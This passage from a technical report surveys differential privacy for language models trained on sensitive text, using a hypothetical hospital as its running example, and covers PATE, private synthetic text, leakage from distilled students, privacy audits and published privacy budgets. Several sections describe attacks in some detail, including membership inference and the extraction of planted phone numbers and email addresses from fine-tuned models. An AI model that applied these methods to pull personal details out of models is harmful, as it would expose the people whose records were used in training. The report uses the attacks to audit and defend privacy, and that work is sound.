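Suppose the hospital wants a model that picks a follow-up clinic for each letter, and it splits its 50,000 notes among 250 teachers. For one public sample letter, 180 teachers choose cardiology, 50 choose respiratory medicine and 20 choose the kidney clinic. Papernot and colleagues, who also used 250 teachers, added noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 20, so a typical draw moves a count by about 20. Draws of +12, −9 and +31 would change the counts to 192, 41 and 51, and the student would still learn "cardiology". By their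 formula, noise would change the winner of this vote less than 0.5% of the time.

Mrs Alder's note is in only one slice. Without it, at most one teacher votes differently, so one count falls by one and another rises by one. The probability of releasing any given label then changes by a factor of at most e^(2/20), which makes ε at most 0.1 for this letter. (The paper quotes 0.05 for this amount of noise, but the bound it proves is 0.1.)

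The proof holds however that one teacher changes. If the hospital splits the notes by patient number, all forty of a patient's notes go to the same teacher, and the same ε covers them all with no extra noise. In the earlier DP-SGD example, patient-level protection made each update 11 to 14 times noisier.

Each label the student receives uses more of the privacy budget. For 100 labels, adding up the per-label ε gives 10, and a general composition rule gives 5.8. Papernot and colleagues got 2.04 at δ = 10^-5 by using the fact that a lopsided vote almost always has the same result with or without any one record. On images of handwritten digits, a student with 100 such labels reached 98.0% accuracy, compared with 99.2% without privacy. But the 2.04 depends on how strongly the teachers agreed, which is itself private information, and it doesn't include the extra noise needed to publish it safely.

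Close votes use the privacy budget poorly because the noise often produces the wrong label and the privacy loss is higher. The version in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018) switches to Gaussian noise and labels an example only when the teachers agree and the student's prediction is still uncertain.

PATE is much better suited to classifying letters than to writing them. If the teachers voted on every token of a 300-token letter, the general rule would give an ε of about 11 for that one letter. Papernot and colleagues also expect tasks with many possible outputs to need more teachers, so each teacher would have fewer notes to learn from.

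### Private synthetic text

The hospital can produce synthetic notes by fine-tuning a generator with DP-SGD. It first puts a short label, such as the diagnosis, in front of each real note so that the generator learns to write notes that match a given label. After training, the hospital prompts the generator with labels, collects as many synthetic notes as it wants and trains other models on them in the ordinary way.

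Only the generator's training uses the real notes, so by the post-processing rule, generating a million notes uses no more of the privacy budget than generating one. If the hospital goes back to the real notes, for example to copy their exact mix of diagnoses or to test which of several synthetic sets works best, each of these steps needs its own noise and its own share of the budget.

### Why plain distillation has no guarantee

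In plain distillation, the hospital fine-tunes a teacher on its notes without noise and trains a student on the teacher's outputs. Post-processing applies here too, so the student is at least as private as the teacher, but this teacher has no finite ε. Suppose it has memorised Mrs Alder's letter and reproduces it in the student's training data. A teacher trained without her letter would almost never write it, so no reasonable ε and δ can satisfy the definition of differential privacy.

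PATE's teachers may memorise their notes just as badly, but people outside the hospital see only the winners of the teachers' noisy votes. Plain distillation poses no privacy risk when the teacher was trained on nothing confidential, as with SEAL, which was trained on examples about invented people.

### Leakage from distilled students

A student model can leak information from confidential text that it was never given. Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026), in *Leaky Students*, studied on-policy distillation, in which the student generates its own answer to a question and is trained to bring its probabilities for each next token closer to the teacher's. The teacher was a public model, but it was also given a reference answer that the student was not. A hospital might use its doctors' annotations as the reference answers.

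Lu and colleagues tested whether an attacker who has a question and its reference answer can tell if the pair was in the training set. They trained eight comparison models on similar data without that pair. They then had the student write eight answers and looked for tokens to which it gave a higher probability than any of the comparison models did. Other tokens counted slightly against membership. They tested 15 students on mathematics, medical exam questions and programming, using 512 training records and 512 others in each test. The attack's average score was 0.875, compared with 0.614 for the best existing attack on each student, where 0.5 is chance.

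The usual test, which measures the probability the student assigns to the reference answer, would have made these students look safe. On medical questions, with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen student and a false-alarm rate of 1%, it identified 1.8% of the training records. The new attack identified 74.0%, or 38.9% when it used only the student's text, without its probabilities. It assumes a strong attacker who has the whole record and similar data for training the comparison models. On mathematics, using a different public dataset for those models lowered the score from 0.916 to 0.772.

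Lu and colleagues then retrained this student with LoRA and with private LoRA at ε = 8. The table shows the share of training records that the attack found at a 1% false-alarm rate, and the change in test score compared with before distillation.

| Training | Subject | Records found | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | Mathematics | 41.8% | +5.00 |
| LoRA | Mathematics | 9.8% | +2.50 |
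| Private LoRA | Mathematics | 1.4% | +1.67 |
| Full fine-tuning | Medical questions | 74.0% | +3.98 |
| LoRA | Medical questions | 26.8% | +2.46 |
| Private LoRA | Medical questions | 2.3% | +0.04 |
| Full fine-tuning | Programming | 43.4% | +0.57 |
| LoRA | Programming | 14.6% | +0.14 |
| Private LoRA | Programming | 2.7% | +0.07 |

Private LoRA brought the attack's success close to that of random guessing, but the student learned almost nothing on medical questions. The 1.67-point gain in mathematics is also less solid than it looks, because it amounts to four more correct answers out of 240 (30 problems, attempted eight times each).

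Better settings might recover some of the loss. The private mathematics run used batches of only 32, so its noise-to-batch ratio was about 22 times that of the hospital's example run. The researchers set δ to one over the number of records, which is looser than the usual advice.

Khadem, Mousavi and colleagues (2026), in *DP-OPD*, also add the noise to the student's updates and keep the teacher public, so the hospital does not have to train a large model privately. At ε = 2, their student reached a perplexity of 41.7 on restaurant and shop reviews and 30.6 on patent abstracts, compared with 44.2 and 32.4 for an earlier method that distils through private synthetic text. They took the earlier method's results from its own paper, and perplexity does not measure whether the student learned any facts.

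### Does private synthetic text teach anything new?

Most tests of private synthetic text are too easy to show how much a model learns from it. In *ContinuousBench*, Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) found that a four-billion-parameter Gemma model classified film reviews with 94.2% accuracy before any fine-tuning. Training on private synthetic reviews raised accuracy to 95.9%, and training on the real reviews raised it to 97.0%.

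They built a harder test from two collections of about 200,000 records each. One describes invented creatures and the other contains news published after the models' training data ends. The main questions cover facts that appear in about 200 of the creature records or at least 200 of the news records, so a model should be able to learn them without memorising any single record. The same base model writes the synthetic text and then learns from it, which rules out gains from copying a stronger model. The table gives the percentage of questions that the four-billion-parameter model answered correctly.

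| What the model trained on | Creatures | News |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.1 | 14.1 |
| Real records, no privacy | 96.4 | 70.4 |
| Synthetic text, no privacy | 92.5 | 65.5 |
| Synthetic text, ε = 100 | 3.8 | 25.9 |
| Real records with DP-SGD, ε = 100 | 4.3 | 27.5 |
| Synthetic text, ε = 10 | 2.9 | 19.6 |
| Real records with DP-SGD, ε = 10 | 2.5 | 21.3 |

These figures come from the paper's full results; its running text gives 13.7% for creatures at ε = 100.

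Synthetic text preserves facts well without privacy protection, but adding protection removes most of them, even at ε = 100, which gives almost no privacy guarantee. Direct private fine-tuning answered only nine more of the 560 news questions correctly at each ε. With a one-billion-parameter model, synthetic text did better on the creatures, scoring 6.9% against 2.1% at ε = 100. Most of the loss therefore happens during private training, and writing the synthetic text adds little.

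The privacy guarantee does not require this loss. By the earlier calculation, even the hospital's much stricter budget would let a model learn a fact that appears in six notes, and these facts appear in 200. Poor settings are not an obvious explanation either, since the private runs used 16 times the batch size and about five times the computing power of ordinary training. Liu and colleagues suspect that clipping causes the loss. Names and numbers are hard to predict, so they produce the longest gradients, and clipping shortens those the most. A run with clipping but no noise would test this.

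The model does better when more articles contain the answer. On the 54 news questions whose answers appear in at least 800 articles, its accuracy rose from 16.7% before training to 40.7% after training on synthetic text at ε = 10. Training on the real articles gave 88.9%.

The synthetic text also looked much better than it was. On a measure of similarity to the real text in style and topic, the creature articles scored 0.83 without privacy and 0.73 at ε = 10, compared with 0.87 between two halves of the real collection. A hospital that checked only whether its synthetic notes read like real ones could miss the loss in quality.

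### Training a generator on noisy scores

Some organisations can't train a generator on their text, even with DP-SGD. Private evolution instead uses a frozen model to write candidate texts, selects among them with the kind of noisy vote that Sha and colleagues used, and has the model rewrite the winners over several rounds. The method can't produce facts that the frozen model hasn't already learned. After training on its output at ε = 10, Liu and colleagues' smaller model answered 0.2% of the creature questions correctly, compared with 1.0% before training.

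Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DP-RFT*, use similar scores to change the generator itself:

1. The generator writes a batch of 128 texts from public prompts.
2. Inside the organisation, software measures how similar each text is to every private document and caps each score.
3. It adds up the scores for each text, adds Gaussian noise and releases the averages.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the generator to write texts that score higher, and the cycle repeats 100 or 200 times.

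A second model, GPT-4o, checks that each text follows its prompt, and a text that fails gets no reward. In a run without noise, removing this check made the synthetic medical abstracts more similar to the real ones but less useful for training.

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 2,000 synthetic documents, or 700 for the meeting transcripts, and measured how often it predicted the next token of real text correctly. The table gives the results at ε = 1. The last column is for GPT-2 fine-tuned with DP-SGD on the same number of real documents.

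| Private documents | Untrained generator | Private evolution | DP-RFT | Direct private fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75,316 medical abstracts | 33.0 | 34.6 | 36.8 | 41.6 |
| 10,000 BBC articles | 33.5 | 32.3 | 33.9 | 39.3 |
| 10,000 chatbot conversations | 33.0 | 43.5 | 45.0 | 47.1 |
| 725 meeting transcripts | 24.0 | 34.0 | 33.4 | 42.1 |

DP-RFT beat private evolution on three of the four collections, but direct private fine-tuning won on all of them. The result on the transcripts may come from having so few documents. The noise in the averaged score has a standard deviation of

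σ · c · √s / n,

where c is the cap, s the number of texts in a batch and n the number of private documents. For the medical abstracts this is about 0.003. For the transcripts it is about 0.37, nearly as large as the average similarity itself, so the score says little about which text is better.

The order reversed when a small BERT model replaced GPT-2. At ε = 1, BERT reached 16.8% on the medical abstracts after training on DP-RFT's output, compared with about 6% after direct private fine-tuning on 2,000 real abstracts. Direct private fine-tuning on all 75,316 real abstracts reached 17.6%, so much of DP-RFT's lead came from limiting the other method to a small sample. DP-RFT stayed ahead on the conversations and the transcripts.

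The privacy proof has a small gap because it assumes that no score is below −c, while the algorithm caps scores only from above. Similarity scores are rarely strongly negative, and capping them at both ends would close the gap. The hospital faces a more serious limit, because an average similarity score can steer a generator towards the right topics and format but carries almost no information about any single fact.

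### When synthetic text is worth its cost

Dufour and Duncan tested two alternatives to direct private fine-tuning on their discharge summaries. In the first, they trained the same small model on synthetic notes from a private generator with three billion parameters. In the second, a private teacher model scored the synthetic notes for all 50 diagnosis codes, and they trained the small model to match those scores. The generator and the teacher each used half of the privacy budget. The table gives micro-F1, which was 0.521 without privacy.

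| Route | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 6 | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct private fine-tuning | 0.258 | 0.279 | 0.304 | 5–10 |
| Synthetic notes | 0.220 | 0.228 | 0.222 | 14–15 |
| Synthetic notes with a second teacher's scores | 0.217 | 0.289 | 0.330 | 38–49 |

For a single known task, direct private fine-tuning is the sensible default. It was the best method at ε = 2 and the fastest of the three at every budget. Distillation from two teachers did better at ε = 4 and 6, though that result comes from one random seed. Training on synthetic notes alone came last or nearly last at every budget, and improved little as the budget grew.

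The usual argument for synthetic text is that it can be reused across tasks, but six tasks may not be enough to justify it here. Direct fine-tuning at ε = 2 still beat synthetic notes at ε = 6. By the rule for combining Gaussian guarantees, the hospital could train six separate classifiers at ε = 2 each within a total of ε = 6. If the other tasks behave like this one, each classifier would do better than one trained on the synthetic notes.

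Synthetic text makes more sense when the hospital expects dozens of uses, including trial runs to choose settings, or cannot list them in advance.

Synthetic text also has uses that a privately fine-tuned classifier does not. Engineers who are not allowed to see patient notes can read synthetic ones to find formatting problems and test their software, and the hospital can share them with a university or a supplier. These uses need realistic notes more than accurate ones, although private generators tend to write shorter and less varied text. If the released model must contain information found only in the hospital's notes, neither route is reliable yet at the privacy budgets in these experiments.

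## Attack experiments: what leaks from models fine-tuned at a given budget

A privacy budget limits how much a fine-tuned model can leak, but the model may leak far less than the limit allows. Developers can measure the leakage by attacking their own model, a test called a privacy audit.

### How an audit works

Suppose the hospital writes 2,000 notes about invented patients, adds a random half to the training data as canaries and keeps the other half out. After fine-tuning, it measures how well the model predicts each note and flags the ones the model predicts best. If it flags 300 of the planted notes and 10 of the others, the attack has a true positive rate of 30% and a false positive rate of 1%.

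The definition of differential privacy limits the true positive rate for a given ε. Rearranging the formula gives a lower limit on ε:

ε ≥ ln((true positive rate − δ) / false positive rate).

In this example ε is at least ln 30, or about 3.4. If the hospital's privacy accountant had reported ε = 2, there would have to be a mistake, such as clipping the batch average instead of each note's gradient. The limit is tighter with Gaussian noise, where the same attack result requires a μ of at least Φ⁻¹(0.30) − Φ⁻¹(0.01), or about 1.8. That corresponds to an ε of at least about 8.8 at δ = 10^-5.

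A failed attack gives no upper limit on ε, partly because the number of canaries limits how large an ε an audit can prove. If the hospital flagged all 1,000 planted notes and none of the others, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence). The audit would then prove only that ε is above about 5.8, even if the model had memorised every note word for word. The canaries are also all in one training run, so their scores are not independent, and correcting for this lowers the provable ε further.

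An attack may also fail because it is weak. *JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) attacks diffusion language models, which fill in masked words in any order instead of writing from left to right. The attack uses the base model to pick the 64 tokens in a text that are hardest to predict, masks them together, and compares how well the base and fine-tuned models restore them. The paper reports the AUC, the chance that the attack scores a random training text higher than a random text from outside the training set. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

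The JUMP attack was tested on two models, with seven and eight billion parameters, fine-tuned on 1,000 documents from each of six sources. Its average AUC was 0.902 on one model and 0.942 on the other, compared with 0.819 and 0.851 for an earlier attack. At a 1% false positive rate, JUMP found 47% of the first model's training documents, while the earlier attack found 26%. An auditor who had only the earlier attack would have underestimated the leakage from these models. JUMP depends on access to the base model, which anyone can download if the hospital starts from an open one. A version without the base model had an AUC of 0.609 and 0.638.

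### Repeated phone numbers and email addresses

*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) tests whether an attacker can extract a detail that appears in many records. This is common in hospitals, where a phone number may be at the top of every note in a patient's file.

They fine-tuned four models of one or two billion parameters with LoRA on 75,000 examples of three tasks: sorting news by topic, MNLI, and listing the personal details in a text. They also planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. The attacker gave the model the text before a planted detail and checked whether the continuation contained that detail. The table shows the percentage of planted details the attacker recovered, averaged over three training runs.

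| Model | 20 copies, no protection | 20 copies, clipping only | 50 copies, no protection | 50 copies, clipping only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 94.7 | 38.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 94.0 | 93.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7.7 | 5.7 | 61.7 | 83.3 |
| VaultGemma-1B | 6.3 | 0.3 | 45.8 | 45.0 |

Clipping without noise delays but does not prevent the leak. It limits the influence of each copy, but fifty copies can still push the model in the same direction fifty times. With Gemma-3-1B, clipping made extraction easier at 50 copies. It also raised the model's MNLI accuracy from 74.6% to 78.3%, so the clipped model may have learned more from all its training data.

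In 9,600 attempts, the attacker recovered 2,231 details without protection, 1,382 with clipping alone, and none with noise added for ε = 5. With that noise, the attacker still recovered none when sampling ten answers for each detail instead of one.

Most of the 9,600 attempts involved details with few copies, which the unprotected models rarely revealed either, so the total makes the evidence look stronger than it is. At 50 copies there were 240 attempts per model, and no successes in 240 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%. Noor and colleagues warn that their result does not prove extraction impossible, since a stronger attack might succeed.

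Differential privacy did not guarantee this result. The guarantee covers one copy of a detail, for which ε = 5 with Gaussian noise means a μ of about 1.1. For fifty copies μ is 56, which sets no useful limit on an attacker. The noise still worked, probably because each copy's contribution was small next to it and because a whole phone number is hard to recover. A hospital that relied on this protection would have experimental evidence for it but no proof.

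### A model that learns little leaks little

The private models were also much less accurate. At ε = 5, MNLI accuracy fell from 78.8% to 47.4% for Llama-3.2-1B and from 86.5% to 73.8% for Gemma-2-2B. VaultGemma-1B scored 32.4%, no better than guessing, and a model that learns so little of its task probably memorizes few phone numbers too.

Some of this loss comes from the training settings. Noor and colleagues used the same learning rate and batches of 64 for the private and non-private runs to isolate the effect of the noise, and did not tune the settings for private training. The Gaussian shortcut gives a noise-to-batch ratio of at least 0.006, six times that of the hospital's example run.

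In a second experiment, the researchers chose settings for each model by its accuracy on the three tasks. The accuracy loss on MNLI at ε = 5 shrank to about eight points for both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-3-1B, but was still 32 points for Llama. The attacker again recovered nothing from the private models. This is better evidence that noise prevents extraction, because Gemma-2-2B still reached 79.2% on MNLI and scored 0.962 out of 1 for listing personal details.

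The second experiment also tested ε = 3 and ε = 8. The attacker recovered nothing at any of the three budgets, and a membership inference attack performed close to random guessing. Accuracy hardly changed, with Gemma-2-2B scoring 78.9% on MNLI at ε = 3 and 79.6% at ε = 8. A hospital cannot conclude from this that ε = 8 is as safe as ε = 3, because attacks that fail at every budget give no way to compare the budgets.

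The second experiment also casts doubt on the differences between models in the table above. With the shared settings and no protection, the attacker recovered none of the details that VaultGemma had seen 10 times and 1.1% of those that Gemma-3-1B had. With settings chosen for each model, it recovered 95.8% and 93.6% respectively. The two models had seemed to resist memorisation mainly because the shared settings trained them too gently.

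Membership inference was a poor guide to which details the attacker could extract. Noor and colleagues gave each planted detail a membership score and tested whether the attacker extracted the details with higher scores. The best membership attack they used predicted extraction with an AUC of only 0.544, while a simpler score, based on how well the model predicted the detail, reached 0.691. The hospital therefore needs to test extraction directly to find out whose phone number the model will reveal.

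### Membership inference at ε = 8 and ε = 0.1

Detecting membership is much easier than extracting a phone number, so membership tests should reveal leakage that extraction tests miss. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) ran membership tests in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, mainly on Pythia 1B, a model whose pretraining text is public. They could therefore choose private text that resembled the pretraining data, such as books, code and emails from the same collections, and private text that did not, such as German Wikipedia articles and chat dialogues with summaries. The privacy unit was a piece of 256 tokens.

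The experiments compared full fine-tuning, training only the last layer, LoRA and prefix-tuning. The strongest attacker had a shadow model, a copy of the base model that the attacker fine-tunes in the same way on similar text. A weaker attacker had only the base model. The table shows the average AUC over the four training methods.

| Private text | Attacker has | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
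| Similar to pretraining text | Shadow model | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Similar to pretraining text | Base model | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Different from pretraining text | Shadow model | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Different from pretraining text | Base model | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Without noise, even the weaker attacker could nearly always tell training text from other text. At ε = 8, the weaker attacker did little better than guessing, but the attacker with a shadow model still had a clear advantage. To build a shadow model for the hospital's system, an attacker would need a large set of similar notes, perhaps from another hospital.

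The figures for ε = 0.1 cannot be right as a measure of what the model leaks. If δ is negligible, the definition of differential privacy limits the AUC to

e^ε / (1 + e^ε),

which is 0.525 at ε = 0.1. The averages of 0.61 and 0.64 are well above this, and one result, for full fine-tuning on code, is 0.80. Some of the figures for ε = 8 also look too high. Gaussian noise with that budget and δ = 10^-5 limits the AUC to about 0.88, but training only the last layer on the chat dialogues gave 0.98.

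The shadow model is the most likely source of the problem. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned it on a different part of the same dataset. If their non-member texts came from that part, the shadow model had already been trained on them. The attack compares the two models' errors, so it could then have separated members from non-members even if the private model had learned nothing. The researchers also searched over the attack's settings and reported the best AUC, which biases the figures upward.

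Two patterns in the results support this explanation. The excess appears only in the attacks that use a shadow model, and it barely changes with the amount of noise. On text similar to the pretraining data, training the last layer gave an AUC of 0.70 at ε = 8 and 0.71 at ε = 0.1, whereas real leakage should fall sharply when the budget becomes 80 times smaller.

The shadow model cannot explain everything, because Marek and colleagues also measured exposure, which requires no other model. They planted canaries, each a short run of tokens at the start of a record. Exposure is 8 if the model ranks the planted canary above all 256 alternatives, and averages about 1.44 if the model has memorised nothing. After full fine-tuning on text similar to the pretraining data, the average exposure for canaries made of random tokens was 1.56 at ε = 8 but 3.74 at ε = 0.1. Under the definition of differential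 privacy, the average should be at most about 1.6 at ε = 0.1.

One possible reason is that the canaries were not separate secrets. They were all made from the same ten tokens and appeared in 1% of the records, while the guarantee covers one record. Some of the private runs may also have been faulty. Either way, these experiments do not support Marek and colleagues' conclusion that effective protection needs an ε below 0.1. A model with a valid guarantee of ε = 0.1 could not leak this much, so the results suggest an error in the tests or in the training.

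Comparisons within the benchmark may still be informative. Text similar to the pretraining data seemed to leak more, even when it had not been in that data. Marek and colleagues regard this as a general trade-off, because pretraining on similar text also makes the fine-tuned model more accurate. The effect varied with the fine-tuning method, however. In a shadow-model attack at ε = 8, the AUC against prefix-tuning was 0.90 on similar text and 0.63 on different text. The AUC against last-layer training was 0.70 and 0.87, respectively.

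LoRA reduced leakage more consistently. For private models with the same perplexity on code, the attack had an AUC of 0.60 after LoRA and 0.83 after full fine-tuning. LoRA is therefore a reasonable choice for the hospital, which would probably choose it anyway to save memory.

### Equal budgets, unequal leakage

Two models with the same ε can leak very different amounts. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models on 33,000 Enron emails and Llama-2 models on profiles of invented authors. For each ε, they varied the batch size, number of steps and learning rate, and adjusted the noise to keep the guarantee the same. They discarded every model that gained less than 90% as much from fine-tuning as the best one, so the differences did not come from models that had failed to learn.

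The Llama models were asked which genre each invented author wrote in. When paraphrased profiles made the dataset four times larger, some seven-billion-parameter models at ε = 8 named the right genre more than 80% of the time, while others got almost none right. For the emails, the test was to find the shortest prompt that made the model output a given phone number or signature, since a secret that a very short prompt can elicit must be stored in the model. Differences between models with the same ε grew with model size, dataset size and privacy budget.

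The learning rate affected memorisation most, followed by the number of steps and then the batch size. For a fixed number of passes through the data, training with larger batches and fewer steps leaked less, which is consistent with the advice to use large batches for accuracy. Higher learning rates, however, often improve private training but also increase memorisation. The usual practice of choosing the most accurate model at a given ε therefore tends to select one that has memorised more.

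The learning rate can matter this much because it is not used to calculate ε. If the hospital set the learning rate to zero, ε would be the same, even though the model would learn nothing and could leak nothing. The guarantee has to hold for every learning rate, so the finished model may leak far less than ε allows.

Runs with the same ε can also have different trade-off curves. Hu and colleagues compared runs of 150, 500 and 2,000 steps that all had ε = 4 at δ = 10^-6. At a larger δ the longest run had the largest ε, and at a smaller δ it had the smallest. This is another reason to report the whole curve or, where it fits well, μ.

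Some of the variation may come from the accounting, because Hu and colleagues shuffled their data but calculated ε for Poisson sampling. The resulting error depends on the noise level and the batch size, so their runs may not all have had the same true ε. This would not explain the effect of the learning rate.

Their secrets were very different from those of Noor and colleagues, whose models leaked nothing at ε = 8, so the results don't necessarily conflict. A genre comes from a short list and is easy to guess, whereas a phone number is close to random. The paraphrasing also put each author's genre into at least four records. At ε = 8, four records together have a μ of about 6.7, so the guarantee hardly limits how well a model can learn the genre. Diagnoses are more like genres than phone numbers, since there are relatively few common ones and doctors repeat them from note to note.

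A standard audit did not predict which models memorised most. Hu and colleagues planted canaries in each run, compared the model's errors on planted and held-back canaries, and converted the difference into a lower limit on ε. This limit correlated only weakly with the memorisation of real secrets (−0.13) and much more strongly with the model's general performance (−0.71). Hu and colleagues could not tell whether the audit was too weak or whether memorisation is unrelated to the true ε.

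When one model passes an extraction test, the hospital therefore learns little about the next. A model trained at ε = 6 with a higher learning rate could fail a test that an earlier model at ε = 8 passed. The hospital should run the test on every model it plans to release, using details from its own notes as well as canaries.

### Does public pretraining make "private" fine-tuning misleading?

Developers pretrained nearly all of these models without noise on text scraped from the web. In a 2024 position paper, Florian Tramèr, Gautam Kamath and Nicholas Carlini questioned whether such models should be called private, since text on the public web can still be sensitive, such as stolen files or details that people post about others. If a model advertised as private repeated such details, the public could lose trust in differential privacy itself.

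Private fine-tuning does not remove what a model memorised earlier. Marek and colleagues tested Pythia 1B on 505 passages from its pretraining data that a larger Pythia model was known to have memorised. After fine-tuning with most methods, the model could still reproduce more than 460 of them, whatever the budget. With prefix-tuning the number fell to about 430 at ε = 0.1.

Defenders of private fine-tuning can fairly reply that the guarantee was never meant to cover the base model. Anyone can already extract the web text from that model, so the hospital's release adds little to the risk, although fine-tuning can sometimes make text the base model had already memorised easier to extract. But if the hospital calls its model "private" without stating that ε covers only its notes, patients will reasonably assume that the guarantee covers more.

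Another response is to pretrain the base model privately too, as Google did with VaultGemma. But its guarantee covers single sequences of text, not everything on the web about one person. Private pretraining also lowers accuracy considerably. After ordinary fine-tuning with settings chosen for each model, VaultGemma scored 59.9% on MNLI in Noor and colleagues' tests, compared with 80.6% for Gemma-3-1B, which has about the same number of parameters. Private pretraining does not protect the fine-tuning data either, and the same VaultGemma model leaked nearly all the details that appeared 10 times in that data.

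Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini also doubted that the usual benchmarks show how well private fine-tuning would work on sensitive data. Film reviews and general English sentences are common on the web, so a pretrained model needs to learn very little from the private examples. Hospital notes are rarer on the web. Dufour and Duncan measured large losses on discharge summaries, and Liu and colleagues measured large losses on new facts, which supports this criticism.

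Their last objection was that the best pretrained models are too large for most people to run, so users have to send their private data to a company with more computing power. This applies more to individuals than to a hospital, which can fine-tune a model with a few billion parameters on its own machines. The hospital would still give up some accuracy, because larger models usually lose less to the noise.

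The hardest case is a person whose information is in both the pretraining and the fine-tuning data, such as a patient whose illness was in the local news before the hospital trained on the notes. Marek and colleagues propose a joint audit for this case. The auditor randomly assigns a text to the pretraining data, the fine-tuning data, both or neither, and an attacker with access to the base and fine-tuned models tries to work out which. The full audit requires pretraining models from scratch, which no hospital could afford. A cheaper first step is to search the pretraining text for patients' names, which is possible only for models with published pretraining text, such as Pythia and OLMo.

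## Deployed systems: the budgets organisations use

Organisations that release a private model or use one in a product must choose a privacy budget, and some publish it. The table lists five systems that learned from text people had written. Google reports the budgets for its keyboard models as ρ, the measure used in zero-concentrated differential privacy. The table shows these as ε, converted with the exact formula for Gaussian noise.

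| System | Privacy unit | ε | δ | Who adds the noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, Google (2025) | 1,024 tokens | 2 | 1.1 × 10^-10 | Google |
| Keyboard models, Google (2023) | One phone | 4.5–13.7 | 10^-10 | Google's server |
| Keyboard test model, Google (2026) | One phone | 4.1 | 10^-10 | A published program on protected hardware |
| Reply suggestions, Microsoft (2020) | One user over six months | 4 | 10^-7 | Microsoft |
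| New-word collection, Apple (2017) | One user for one day | 16 | 0 | The phone |

### VaultGemma

Google pretrained VaultGemma in 100,000 DP-SGD steps on 2,048 chips, with batches of about 518,000 sequences. The noise multiplier σ was 0.61, so the ratio of noise to batch size was about 0.0000012, some 800 times smaller than in the hospital's example run.

The dataset has 13 trillion tokens, or nearly 13 billion sequences. If the run used all of them, δ is slightly larger than one over the number of sequences, whereas the usual advice is to set it far below that.

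*VaultGemma* compares the model with a non-private Gemma of the same size and with the largest GPT-2, from 2019. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most plausible of four endings to a short passage, and TriviaQA consists of factual questions.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
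| TriviaQA | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google calls VaultGemma's performance comparable to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. This is generous for HellaSwag, where VaultGemma trails GPT-2 by almost nine points. VaultGemma trails Gemma 3 most on TriviaQA, which is consistent with the loss of facts that Ramesh and colleagues measured. Some of the gap to Gemma 3 has causes other than privacy, since VaultGemma uses Gemma 2's data and older training recipe.

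Google tested VaultGemma for memorisation by giving it the first 50 tokens of about a million passages from its training data and checking whether it produced the next 50. It never did, even when the check allowed 10% of the text to differ. Every non-private Gemma model in the comparison reproduced some passages. The test detects only near-verbatim copies, so a model could pass it and still state a private fact in other words.

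The guarantee weakens when text recurs. Suppose a newspaper's website reported Mrs Alder's illness. If the report sits in one training sequence, VaultGemma answers questions about her almost as if it had not been trained on the report. If ten websites copied the report, the group privacy rule gives ε = 20, which guarantees very little. Google's data preparation could also draw the same document up to seven times and count each copy as a separate unit. Seven copies have an ε of 14 and a δ of about 2 in 100,000, although documents from most sources were drawn fewer than three times. The guarantee also weakens for a long document that spreads over several sequences.

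Google says in its announcement of *VaultGemma* that the model can generally provide a fact that appears in many training sequences, and that protecting whole users would be better where the data can be matched to them. Hospital notes, for example, can be matched to patients. Google suggests VaultGemma as a base for fine-tuning on healthcare and financial data, but its privacy guarantee would not cover the notes a hospital used for fine-tuning.

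### Google's keyboard models

Google began working on federated training for Gboard, its phone keyboard, in 2017, and its formal privacy guarantees date from 2022, according to Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (2024). The models suggest the next word or rank candidates as someone types, and have only 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters.

Phones join a training round only while they are charging and on an unmetered connection, so Google can't sample them at random and loses the privacy gain from random sampling. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes training with DP-FTRL, an algorithm that doesn't need random sampling. DP-FTRL adds noise to the running total of all updates so far. In each round it replaces the old total's noise with the new total's, so the noise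 builds up much more slowly than if every round added a fresh amount.

The privacy loss depends on how many times one phone takes part and how many rounds pass between its turns. A timer on each phone enforces the gap. *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees* (McMahan and Thakurta, 2022) presented a Spanish model with a 24-hour timer and an ε of about 8.5. The model's successor had a six-day timer and an ε of about 5.4, and it was slightly more accurate, helped by pretraining on public web text.

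Each round combined updates from at least 6,500 phones, with σ = 7. Xu and colleagues also tried 500 phones with σ = 0.54, which gives the same noise-to-batch ratio. Final accuracy was about the same in the languages they compared, so the extra phones allowed stronger privacy without reducing accuracy. The results don't carry over to a hospital with 3,571 patients, mainly because they would not fill one round. The number of available phones matters even among Google's models, and the one for Portugal, with an estimated 830,000, has the weakest guarantee, at ε = 13.7.

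For some languages the previous model was a neural network trained without differential privacy, so live tests on users' phones approximately measure how much the noise worsened predictions. The last two columns give the changes in how often people accepted a suggestion and how often the prediction matched the word they typed.

| Model | ε | Suggestions accepted | Predictions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
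| English (US) | 11.2 | −0.39% | +0.11% |
| English (US), with secure aggregation | 4.5 | −0.30% | +0.15% |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 6.2 | +0.18% | +0.29% |
| English (India) | 10.4 | +0.19% | +0.40% |

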